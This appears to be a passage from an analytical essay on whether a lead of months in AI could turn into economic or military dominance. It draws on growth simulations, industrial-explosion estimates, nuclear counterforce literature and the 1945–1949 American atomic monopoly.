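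Hardware shortages interrupt this loop, but they don't necessarily help the follower. A richer leader can buy chips and power stations faster, run more AI, learn more, and become richer still. When investment is fast, the lead widens if βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ).

### Why a longer head start doesn't decide the outcome

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing values at random from wide ranges. Each row of the table covers 500 simulations.

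| Head start | Investment | Heads back to parity | Gap widens, but not to 100-fold | 100-fold income gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
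| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

With fast investment, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raises the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 45.8 to 62.0 per cent, while the share heading back to parity barely changes. In runs between these two outcomes, the leader's income is on average only about 30 per cent higher after 20 years.

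The equations almost guarantee this pattern, because whether a gap grows or shrinks in the long run depends on the strength of the feedback, not on the gap's initial size. Suppose the leader is 10 per cent ahead, a log gap of about 0.1, and the log gap grows by 20 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The leader will be a hundredfold ahead after about 19 years. Starting with a log gap of 0.2 shortens this to just under 16 years. If the log gap instead shrinks by 20 per cent a year, both leads fade.

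In this model, American policies that stretched a lead from 6 to 24 months would strengthen a lead that was already self-reinforcing, but wouldn't make a fading lead last. To do that, they would have to change the feedback, for example by making copying harder.

A head start in the model is a period in which the leader pulls ahead for reasons outside the model, at a speed drawn at random, so it isn't the same as a lag in months. A six-month head start at a middling speed puts the leader's technology about 28 per cent ahead, while 24 months at the highest speed puts it more than seven times ahead.

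Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive λ₁, meaning that AI progress reinforced itself. These runs took about 10 years on average to reach the gap, and the fastest took about three. In another 80 runs, the leader's income bought it a growing advantage in hardware, and in the remaining two, the loop between use and improvement produced the gap alone. These 82 runs took a median of 14.5 years.

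The percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁. Whenever λ₁ is positive, the gap eventually widens, whatever the other values are. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so the choice of range alone made about 62.5 per cent of the runs diverge. The upper limit of 0.50 rests on the assumptions that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up is not copied.

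Sytsma drew β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1, because nobody has measured them. With those ranges, βρ exceeds λ₁λ₂ in about 86 per cent of the draws where λ₁ is negative, although hardware shortages then prevent many of these leads from widening. Ranges that assumed stronger copying or weaker learning from use could produce mostly convergence. The follower in the model also doesn't try harder as it falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if it did, fewer leads would keep widening, and those that did would eventually level off at some very large size.

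The simulations are more useful for comparing causes than for estimating how likely dominance is. Sytsma also leaves open how a hundredfold income gap would lead to military dominance.

### Acting at a fivefold gap

Sytsma also tested two policies that the follower adopts only once the leader's income is five times its own. One, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supplies it needs to build more data centres. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on access to platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20, among runs that would otherwise have reached that gap.

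| Does AI progress reinforce itself? | Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Yes | containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| No | denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| No | containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years if AI progress reinforced itself and 6.9 years if it didn't. Acting earlier helped, and in the self-reinforcing runs, strong denial at the earliest trigger point succeeded about a quarter of the time.

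The policies do poorly against self-reinforcing progress partly because they are mild. Medium denial lowers λ₁ by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, while λ₁ can be as high as 0.50. A policy that stopped the leader's AI research would do much better, but it would require sabotage or war, which the model leaves out.

A follower with a fifth of the leader's income also seems unlikely to be able to impose full-stack denial. The United States can attempt something similar against China today through export controls, but China has no equivalent leverage over American AI. If China became the follower in Sytsma's sense, it would probably have to act well before the income gap reached fivefold.

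### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Writing for Forethought in August 2025, Tom Davidson argues that once machines can do all the work, a larger economy would grow faster, because its output can buy more machines, which produce more output. The largest economy would then keep increasing its share of world output until it produced nearly everything, without its government having to attack anyone or break any international rule.

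But the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow the American one. A country or trading bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce that much, and Davidson thinks AI could get the United States there alone. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar gain would raise the American share to about 70 per cent. He presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, since eight times a quarter would be twice the world's output.

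No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But the American share of world output would stay the same, and if American output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The United States could also separate gradually, or threaten to separate to get trading terms that let it keep growing faster.

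Davidson is less confident that the United States could stop other countries from copying its growth. AI would supply a huge amount of thinking, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell to German manufacturers, for example. With guidance from that AI, German workers would build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. To prevent this, Washington would have to ban very profitable sales and risk losing the customers to Chinese AI. It might do so if the United States and its allies set out together to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power and wanted to dominate the world.

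A successful bloc might also become a threat to its own members. If 51 people out of 100 could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might choose not to form the bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could forbid half of its economy from breaking away.

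He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading, and he doesn't know whether it would make that effort. The requirement is a little easier in a contest between the United States and China, because the United States could share technology with Germany and still outgrow China, provided Germany didn't pass it on. But the winner would then be an alliance, and its members would have to agree about trade until they had outgrown China.

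### How fast factories and robots could double

Davidson's argument requires output to double at least every couple of years, whereas national economies have recently taken about 30 years to double. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, using American production methods from 2017 and no new inventions.

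Binder starts from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, along with data on the machines and buildings each industry owns. These show how much steel, electricity, machinery and other inputs each industry needs to produce more. He then finds the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything it made. Today a country gains little by building another factory it can't staff, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Robots would remove that limit. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

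An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Construction delays would also slow growth, but Binder still estimates a doubling time well under two years. Replacing fossil fuels would bring it closer to two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, also by Binder, gives a shorter central estimate of four to eight months because it allows producers to change their methods to suit robots.

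The next table applies these doubling times to a lead, assuming that both countries' automated economies start at the same size and grow at the same pace.

| Doubling time | Output ratio with a 6-month lead | Output ratio with a 12-month lead | Lead needed for a 100-fold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 13 years |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2 | 6.6 years |
| 8 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.4 years |
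| 4 months | 2.8 | 8 | 2.2 years |
| 1 month | 64 | 4,096 | 6.6 months |

Under Binder's main estimate, a six-month lead gives the leader 1.4 times the follower's output. That would matter in a long war, but many countries have a larger advantage over their neighbours today. Binder's own example is a two-year lead, which gives the leader four times the follower's output.

A lead of a few months becomes economically overwhelming only if output doubles about every month. Davidson considers a similar case, in which one company temporarily monopolizes frontier AI. If the company owned $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months to overtake the $400 trillion owned by everyone else, its capital would have to double every month. He would bet against that happening soon after AI reached human level, though he later came to think it more plausible if a software intelligence explosion had happened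 first.

Growth would also be slower in the early years than the table suggests. Existing economies have plenty of shops and houses but few robots, and too few of the machine tools needed to make more robots. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. During the first doubling, a six-month lead would give the leader only about 9 per cent more electricity than a rival.

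Chips might slow things further. Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* argue that the most advanced chips could be the hardest thing to double every year, because their supply chain is complicated and slow to expand. Binder doubts it, since chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he admits that he hasn't looked at them in detail. Grilo (2026) makes a broader complaint in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post sharing an interview with Binder: the calculations show that such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, because Binder assumes that AI can already do everything people do, and his tables can't show when that will be true or whether governments would allow the construction.

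### Slow adoption and bottlenecks

Businesses have been much slower to use AI than laboratories have been to improve it. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 22 per cent of firms were using AI in July 2026, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. At that pace, half of all firms would be using it in almost five more years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent the year before. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

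Others think AI is spreading quickly. A speaker on Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* says that it is spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the expected roadblocks haven't appeared. Binder points out that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Once AI can do the work people do, he expects its spread to look more like the arrival of skilled workers than like the spread of cars or trains.

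Many economists expect a modest effect even so. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, has estimated that AI will add only about 1 per cent to American output over a decade. Binder objects that this roughly assumes AI stays at its 2023 level. An argument less vulnerable to that objection is that growth is limited by whatever AI can't do. Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of a company that aims to automate all work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines produced far more power, but that was only one of the things that changed.

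Suppose people must still do a share s of all work, and the other tasks are useless without it. If everyone whose job disappears moves into the remaining work, output can grow by a factor of 1/s before the economy runs out of people. Binder sets s at one-twentieth, which allows twentyfold growth and plenty of time to automate the rest. If people must still do half of the work, output can only double. Even that assumes displaced workers can retrain fairly quickly, for example from accountant to electrician.

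Slow adoption helps the follower only if its businesses adopt AI faster than the leader's do. But because adoption takes years, Chinese businesses would need to be only slightly faster to make up a six-month lag.

### China's factories and power stations

China has a larger industrial base than the United States. According to official figures for 2024, manufacturers in China added about $4.7 trillion in value, compared with about $2.9 trillion in the United States. China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, and the United States about 4,400. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots that year, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000.

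A larger base can make up for a late start. If both economies double every d months and the follower begins with R times as much industry, the leader stays in front only if its lead is longer than

d × log₂R.

Chinese manufacturing is about 1.6 times the size of American manufacturing by value added. If output doubles every year, this advantage equals about eight months of growth, more than enough to offset a six-month lag in AI. If output doubles every four months, it equals less than three months of growth, and the United States stays ahead. The two advantages cancel out at a doubling time of about nine months. The faster industry grows, the more an AI lead matters relative to existing manufacturing capacity.

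China's advantage could be largest at the beginning. By Binder's estimates, the United States would need more than four years of all-out construction to generate as much electricity as China already does, although China uses most of its supply for other things. In his model, an economy growing as fast as possible consists largely of machinery, metals and construction. China is already closer to that mix, since it invests about 40 per cent of its output, compared with about 20 per cent in the United States. Binder could not find reliable Chinese data for his model, but he expects China to grow somewhat faster than the United States because Chinese industry uses more labour.

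Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes a first phase of industrial growth in which AI directs human workers, before robots can do everything. A country with many factories and factory workers would do well in that phase. In the same piece, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to human-level AI.

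Sytsma also thinks that China's ability to build and deploy at scale could give it an advantage without frontier models. His simulations don't test this, because the leader in them never starts behind in technology, deployment or hardware. But his equations can be applied to an example with invented numbers. Suppose American AI is 35 per cent better but China uses 49 per cent more of it. β and ρ are again 0.3, catching up closes a fifth of each gap a year, and there is no shortage of hardware. The American lead in technology then disappears after a little more than three years, and China pulls ahead in both technology and use. If λ₁ is 0.3 instead, so that better AI strongly speeds up research, the United States pulls ahead in both. The outcome in this example depends heavily on whether AI improves mainly through research or through use.

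The comparison would look better for the United States if it could draw on factories in Japan, South Korea and Europe, as Davidson's trading bloc would. China would also be held back by its shortage of chips, since robots and automated offices need computing power. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* uses a central estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain. At that estimate, one server with eight chips could replace about 130 full-time workers, and replacing 100 million workers would take about 6 million chips. China might manage that even with a small fraction of America's supply, though its laboratories would want the same chips for research. But the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. If replacing each worker took ten times as much computation, China would need 60 million chips, and it could have the factories and electricity for an automated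 economy long before it had the chips to run one.

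## How quickly an AI lead becomes military power

Even a much richer United States would not have a decisive advantage over China or Russia unless it could prevent nuclear retaliation. It would have to either remove the rival's ability to retaliate or intimidate it into backing down.

A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate with devastating force. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy examined how AI might threaten this capability in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they described three ways an attacker could overcome it. The attacker could destroy the rival's whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks the rival's leaders would use to order a response. Or it could build missile defences good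 enough to stop whatever the rival launched.

Strategists disagree about how much of an enemy's nuclear arsenal an attacker must destroy. Most academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. American policymakers, however, have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Yet small forces have deterred large ones. According to *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Britain and France never tried to match Moscow's arsenal and built only enough to get through its missile defences.

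### Finding and destroying the weapons

Missile silos are the easiest targets because they don't move. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. They conclude that a plausible strike could now eliminate as many as 200 silos. The table applies their estimates to 200 silos, assuming that each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

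| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Warheads per silo | Average number of silos left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1 | 182 | almost nil |
| 9% | 2 | 166 | almost nil |
| 90% | 1 | 20 | almost nil |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 13% |
| 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 82% |

Failures in a real attack would not be independent, since one design fault could affect hundreds of warheads. The defender might also fire its missiles before the attacker's warheads landed. But silos became vulnerable without advanced AI, so a country that wants to be sure of retaliating has to hide some of its weapons.

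Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine sonar recordings with magnetic readings and satellite radar images of the faint wakes that submarines leave. The software might take only months to write, but someone would still have to build the sensors. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes large constellations of radar and laser satellites, along with underwater drones to follow each submarine once a satellite has spotted it. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

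The defender can jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home, where it can protect them. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But Lieber and Press report that during the Cold War the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, though those submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. An attacker also has to find all of the defender's submarines at once. If it had an independent 95 per cent chance of tracking each of five submarines, it would track all five only 77 per cent of the time.

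Finding the large trucks that Russia and China use as mobile missile launchers is more of a software problem. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. AI trained on pictures of the launchers, which China displays in parades, could narrow the area where each one might be, so that fewer warheads could cover it. The rival might never learn of this ability, because it wouldn't require building anything visible.

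Yet the countermeasures are cheap. A defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster, or shoot down satellites in a crisis. Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI may help the side hiding more than the side looking. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that he calls this a "fog of war machine".

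Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons in peacetime, as Pimpale points out in a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* A surprise attack would therefore have to find only the few submarines at sea, which is much easier than also finding launchers on patrol. But a government that feared such an attack could send its launchers out on patrol long before it could build new ones.

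### Missile defence and command networks

A leader with good missile defences could shoot down missiles it had failed to destroy on the ground. Pimpale writes that the United States now has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage 11 missiles and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all, assuming that each interceptor hits or misses independently and that there are no decoys. China has hundreds of missiles. According to Winter-Levy, even a system that might stop North Korea's much smaller arsenal could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

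Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defence affordable. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so the attacker can always afford to add more missiles. The defender would have the advantage if AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, while the rival's costs stayed the same. But he forecasts only about a tenfold cut, which would make an interceptor cost about as much as the missile.

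Even a tenfold fall in costs requires more than automating office work. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and about a fifth on administration. If AI did all of that work for free, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of the original total, so costs would fall only two- or threefold. Pimpale expects AI to reduce production costs too, because much of the price of components covers testing and design, and large orders would spread those costs over more units. A tenfold fall is possible on that basis, but someone would still have to manufacture and launch the roughly 100,000 orbital interceptors he envisages.

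A rival could also get around the defences with decoys, which usually cost less than interceptors, or with weapons like the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing to reach coastal cities underwater.

An attack on command networks needs much less construction. The American network includes more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers, 700 metres underground, would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that precise weapons and better sensors have nevertheless made command systems much more vulnerable. Winter-Levy thinks AI would matter most through cyber attacks, which might delay a rival's orders long enough for the attacker to destroy the rival's weapons.

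The attacker couldn't test such an operation on the real network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. Some countries have also prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters that may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. Automating these decisions would preserve deterrence but make accidental war more likely.

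### What a lead of months could achieve against a nuclear power

Pimpale estimates that, after gaining a sufficient AI lead, a country would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rivals. He assumes AI progress continues at roughly its recent pace into the mid-2030s. He doesn't say how large a lead is sufficient, only that a smaller one makes the task harder.

Suppose the rival is six months behind and the leader needs two years to get its military system ready. At month 6 the rival has AI as good as the leader had at the start, and it then has 18 months to use that AI on countermeasures before the leader's system is ready. If the leader needs five years, the rival has four and a half. Pimpale replies that the leader can answer each countermeasure faster than the rival can invent the next, but at the recent pace of AI progress, a six-month lead would make the leader only slightly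 faster.

A fast takeoff could change this. Winter-Levy thinks the best opportunity might come from software that suddenly let the leader interpret data it already had, because satellites and interceptors take time to build and rivals can see them. He still expects testing, changes in military doctrine and political doubts to cause delays. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon when nobody could test its accuracy without starting a war. American leaders didn't attack the Soviet Union even when they had a nuclear monopoly, from 1945 to 1949.

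A leader also can't frighten a rival into giving way with a secret advantage, and revealing the advantage gives the rival time to hide its weapons better. To turn a brief, secret ability to disarm its rivals into world domination, the leader would have to start a nuclear war, relying on software it had never tried in battle.

### From software to submarines

Most weapons don't have to disarm a nuclear power to be useful. The time they take to arrive varies enormously, as these programmes show.

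| Kind of power | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software flaws | Anthropic gives partners Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Firefox fixes more security bugs in that month than in all of 2025 | about a month |
| Cyber espionage | Anthropic first releases Claude Code, February 2025 | hackers use it against about 30 organisations, September 2025 | 7 months |
| Small drones | Pentagon announces its Replicator programme, August 2023 | hundreds reportedly in service by August 2025, against a target of thousands | 2 years |
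| Artillery shells | US makes about 14,000 a month, early 2022 | about 40,000 a month in 2025 | 3 years |
| Satellites | SpaceX announces Starlink, January 2015 | first 60 in orbit in 2019, more than 5,000 by late 2023 | 4 to 9 years |
| Missile defence | President Bush orders deployment, December 2002 | first interceptor in 2004, the 44th in 2017 | 2 to 15 years |
| Missile submarines | US Navy orders the first Columbia-class submarine, November 2020 | delivery expected in 2028 or 2029 | about 8 years |

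The table understates how long the slow programmes took, because the Navy had spent years designing the Columbia class before it ordered one. It also shows that design is often not the slow part. American engineers had known how to make artillery shells for generations, but in 2022 the Army needed more machinery, explosives and trained workers to make more of them, and better AI would have done little to provide these.

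Starlink suggests that Pimpale's satellites need not take decades to deploy. Once SpaceX had a factory and reusable rockets, it put thousands of satellites into orbit in under five years. But missile defence shows that a rushed system can be unreliable. The Bush administration got its first interceptors in under two years by installing them before it had finished testing them, and they still miss nearly half the time.

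### Weeks or years

Anthropic claims that governments can field new AI capabilities within weeks. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues instead that armed forces take years to absorb AI, which makes the American lead over open Chinese models "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint". Neither source measures how long fielding takes.

The best evidence that an AI lead can become military power within weeks comes from cyber operations. Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview almost at once, though they used it for defence, to close flaws that an attacker might have used. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. If that account is right, the follower was using the leader's own AI in attacks within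 seven months of its release. Fast conversion gives the leader little advantage if its rival can use the same model.

There is much less evidence for weapons. Anthropic says the Chinese armed forces are buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but buying a model doesn't show that a unit can fight with it. The Cipher Brief's example of military use of DeepSeek is in healthcare.

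American experience supports the slower view. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Talks later broke down because the company would not drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. The claim that a government can deploy a model in weeks holds only if the government controls the model, and this dispute shows that the American government may not.

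OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces can't build them into weapons or sensors. An enemy would also try to cut the connection. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works without reliable communications, but the project is at an early stage. Aaron Estes, a former defence official, told The Cipher Brief that programmes stall between prototype and trusted use because they need clean data, clear authority and connections to old equipment.

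Ukraine has moved faster, adapting the software in its drones during the war. But a military operation can take far longer to prepare than a software update. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked several air bases in Russia with cheap drones it had smuggled into the country in lorries. President Zelensky said the operation had taken more than 18 months to prepare.

Both views could be right about different stages. An army that has never used AI in a weapon may need years to collect the data, change the hardware and train its people. After that, it might install a better model in weeks. A lead of months in AI would be worth much more to a country whose forces had already made these changes. If China makes these changes first, it could get more military use from a model six months behind than the United States gets from the best one. Estes makes a similar point about speed of deployment once models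 are "good enough".

### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to equal the coalition's 20- to 30-year technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Military technology would then have to advance about 7 to 30 times as fast as usual, or 40 to 60 times as fast if the lead were only six months. He also goes beyond the analogy, saying in passages quoted by Amadori and colleagues that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

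In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition led in weapons it had already built and learned to use. The American Abrams tank had been in service since 1980 and the F-117 stealth aircraft since 1983. If the United States had only had the designs, it would have had to fight with older equipment. A lead in AI begins as a lead in designs, and the factories Aschenbrenner has in mind would have to exist before it became a military lead like the coalition's.

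Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related objection, drawing on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's research into electricity and other general-purpose technologies. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics may keep AI from producing them quickly.

A classic model of combat, Lanchester's square law, shows how much numbers can matter. In battles where every weapon can fire at every enemy weapon, a force's strength is

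quality × number².

Under Lanchester's square law, a side with 1.6 times as many drones, the ratio of Chinese to American manufacturing, can match an enemy whose drones are each 2.6 times as effective. China's advantage in making drones is much larger than that. The law is a simplification, and it wouldn't apply if better AI let one side strike without the other being able to strike back. But it suggests that AI would have to make American weapons much better to make up for smaller numbers.

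Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Wu, think that dominance may depend on the size of the gap. In their example, a country at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. They allow for an exception if a country quickly gained a very large lead, perhaps through a new kind of weapon or much better strategic decisions, but they leave open whether any country could do so.

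The Gulf War is an even weaker guide to nuclear forces. Lieber and Press recall that although the coalition's aircraft controlled the sky, it had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. These were the Iraqi weapons most like the launchers an attacker would have to find in China. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but in 1991 even a lead of 20 to 30 years was not enough for this task.

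Technology alone may not even explain the ground war. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misplaced* (1996) that the coalition's weapons were so effective partly because Iraqi troops had prepared their positions badly and failed to keep watch. He argued that a more skilful enemy with the same equipment would have inflicted heavier losses.

### How military innovations spread

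Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how an innovation spreads depends on its cost and on how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. The first country to have a technology may not gain the most from it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 Japan and the United States had stronger carrier forces. If AI requires armed forces to change how they plan and give orders, the leading laboratory's home country may not adapt first.

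Copying the weapons themselves has become harder. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli contrast Germany, which quickly built battleships to rival Britain's *Dreadnought* of 1906, with China, which has struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive espionage. Modern weapons depend on experience that blueprints don't contain. The F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 stealth fighter followed in 2017.

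The follower may take longer than the leader to turn AI capability into military power because it lacks some of the necessary engineering experience. Suppose the leader needs 60 months to build a complex weapon and the follower, six months behind in AI, needs 84. The leader fields its weapon at month 60 and the follower at month 90, so the leader alone has the weapon for 30 months, five times as long as its lead in AI. However, AI could shorten the follower's delay by supplying some of the missing experience.

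Even a long lead in one weapon may give a country little leverage over a rival. The United States had stealth fighters for 12 years before China did, but China's nuclear forces still limited what the United States could demand of it.

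## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949 as a test case

Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that superintelligence will give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for 49 months, from its first atomic test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet Union's on 29 August 1949. During those four years the Soviet Union, which had just lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War, still installed communist governments across Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

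### From one bomb to an arsenal

The United States had very few bombs for most of this period. The table compares the official count, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), with a second series. In that series, the American figures up to 1950 come from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, and the later American figures and all the Soviet ones come from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The average yields are the official total yields divided by the official counts. One kiloton equals 1,000 tons of TNT.

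| Year | US bombs, official count | Average yield, kilotons | US bombs, second series | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 20 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 25 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 25 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 32 | 369 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 80 | 640 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 59 | 1,005 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 62 | 1,436 | 120 |

The two American series probably differ because their figures are for different times of year. From 1946 onwards, each official figure falls between two figures in the other series, as it would if the official figures were mid-year counts and the others were year-end counts. If so, the United States had about 190 bombs on the day of the first Soviet test.

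At short notice, the United States could have used even fewer bombs than these small numbers suggest. In April 1947 it probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and until the end of 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry one. These were B-29 bombers, all based in New Mexico. The National WWII Museum's *Delivering the Atomic Bombs* describes how crews removed most of the gun turrets from such aircraft to save weight, which left the planes less able to fight off interceptors. The bombers also needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew completed it as planned.

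The United States chose some of the delay by demobilising. *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) reports that the planned military budget for 1946 fell from $70 billion to $49 billion, with a cut to $15 billion to follow. In August 1945 the army had expected to make about three bombs a month, but the country built only seven in 1946 and four in 1947. At the expected rate it would have had 50 by early 1947 instead of mid-1948. Production recovered in 1948, when tests proved new designs that allowed more bombs to be made from the same material.

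### What an attack was expected to achieve

In September 1945 American air force planners thought they would need at least 123 atomic bombs, and preferably 466, for a war with another great power. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs during the war, considered these figures excessive. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) finds that the planners saw the bomb as a stronger form of the bombing they had used against Germany and Japan, not as a revolutionary weapon. Their first plan against the Soviet Union, Pincher, called for an atomic air offensive from Britain, Egypt and India while the United States mobilised for an invasion.

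By 1949 the American war plan was TROJAN, which assigned 147 bombs to 70 Soviet cities, according to Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950*. If the dates above are right, the American stockpile passed 147 bombs in about April 1949, 45 months after the first American nuclear test and only four or five months before the first Soviet one. Building enough bombs for TROJAN had therefore used up about nine-tenths of the lead, and carrying out the plan would have left almost no bombs in reserve.

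A military committee then estimated what TROJAN would do if every bomb reached its target. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million, and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They did not expect it to bring surrender or seriously weaken the leadership's control, and they thought most Soviet citizens would probably become more willing to fight. They also thought Soviet armies could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, though they would later run short of fuel and equipment.

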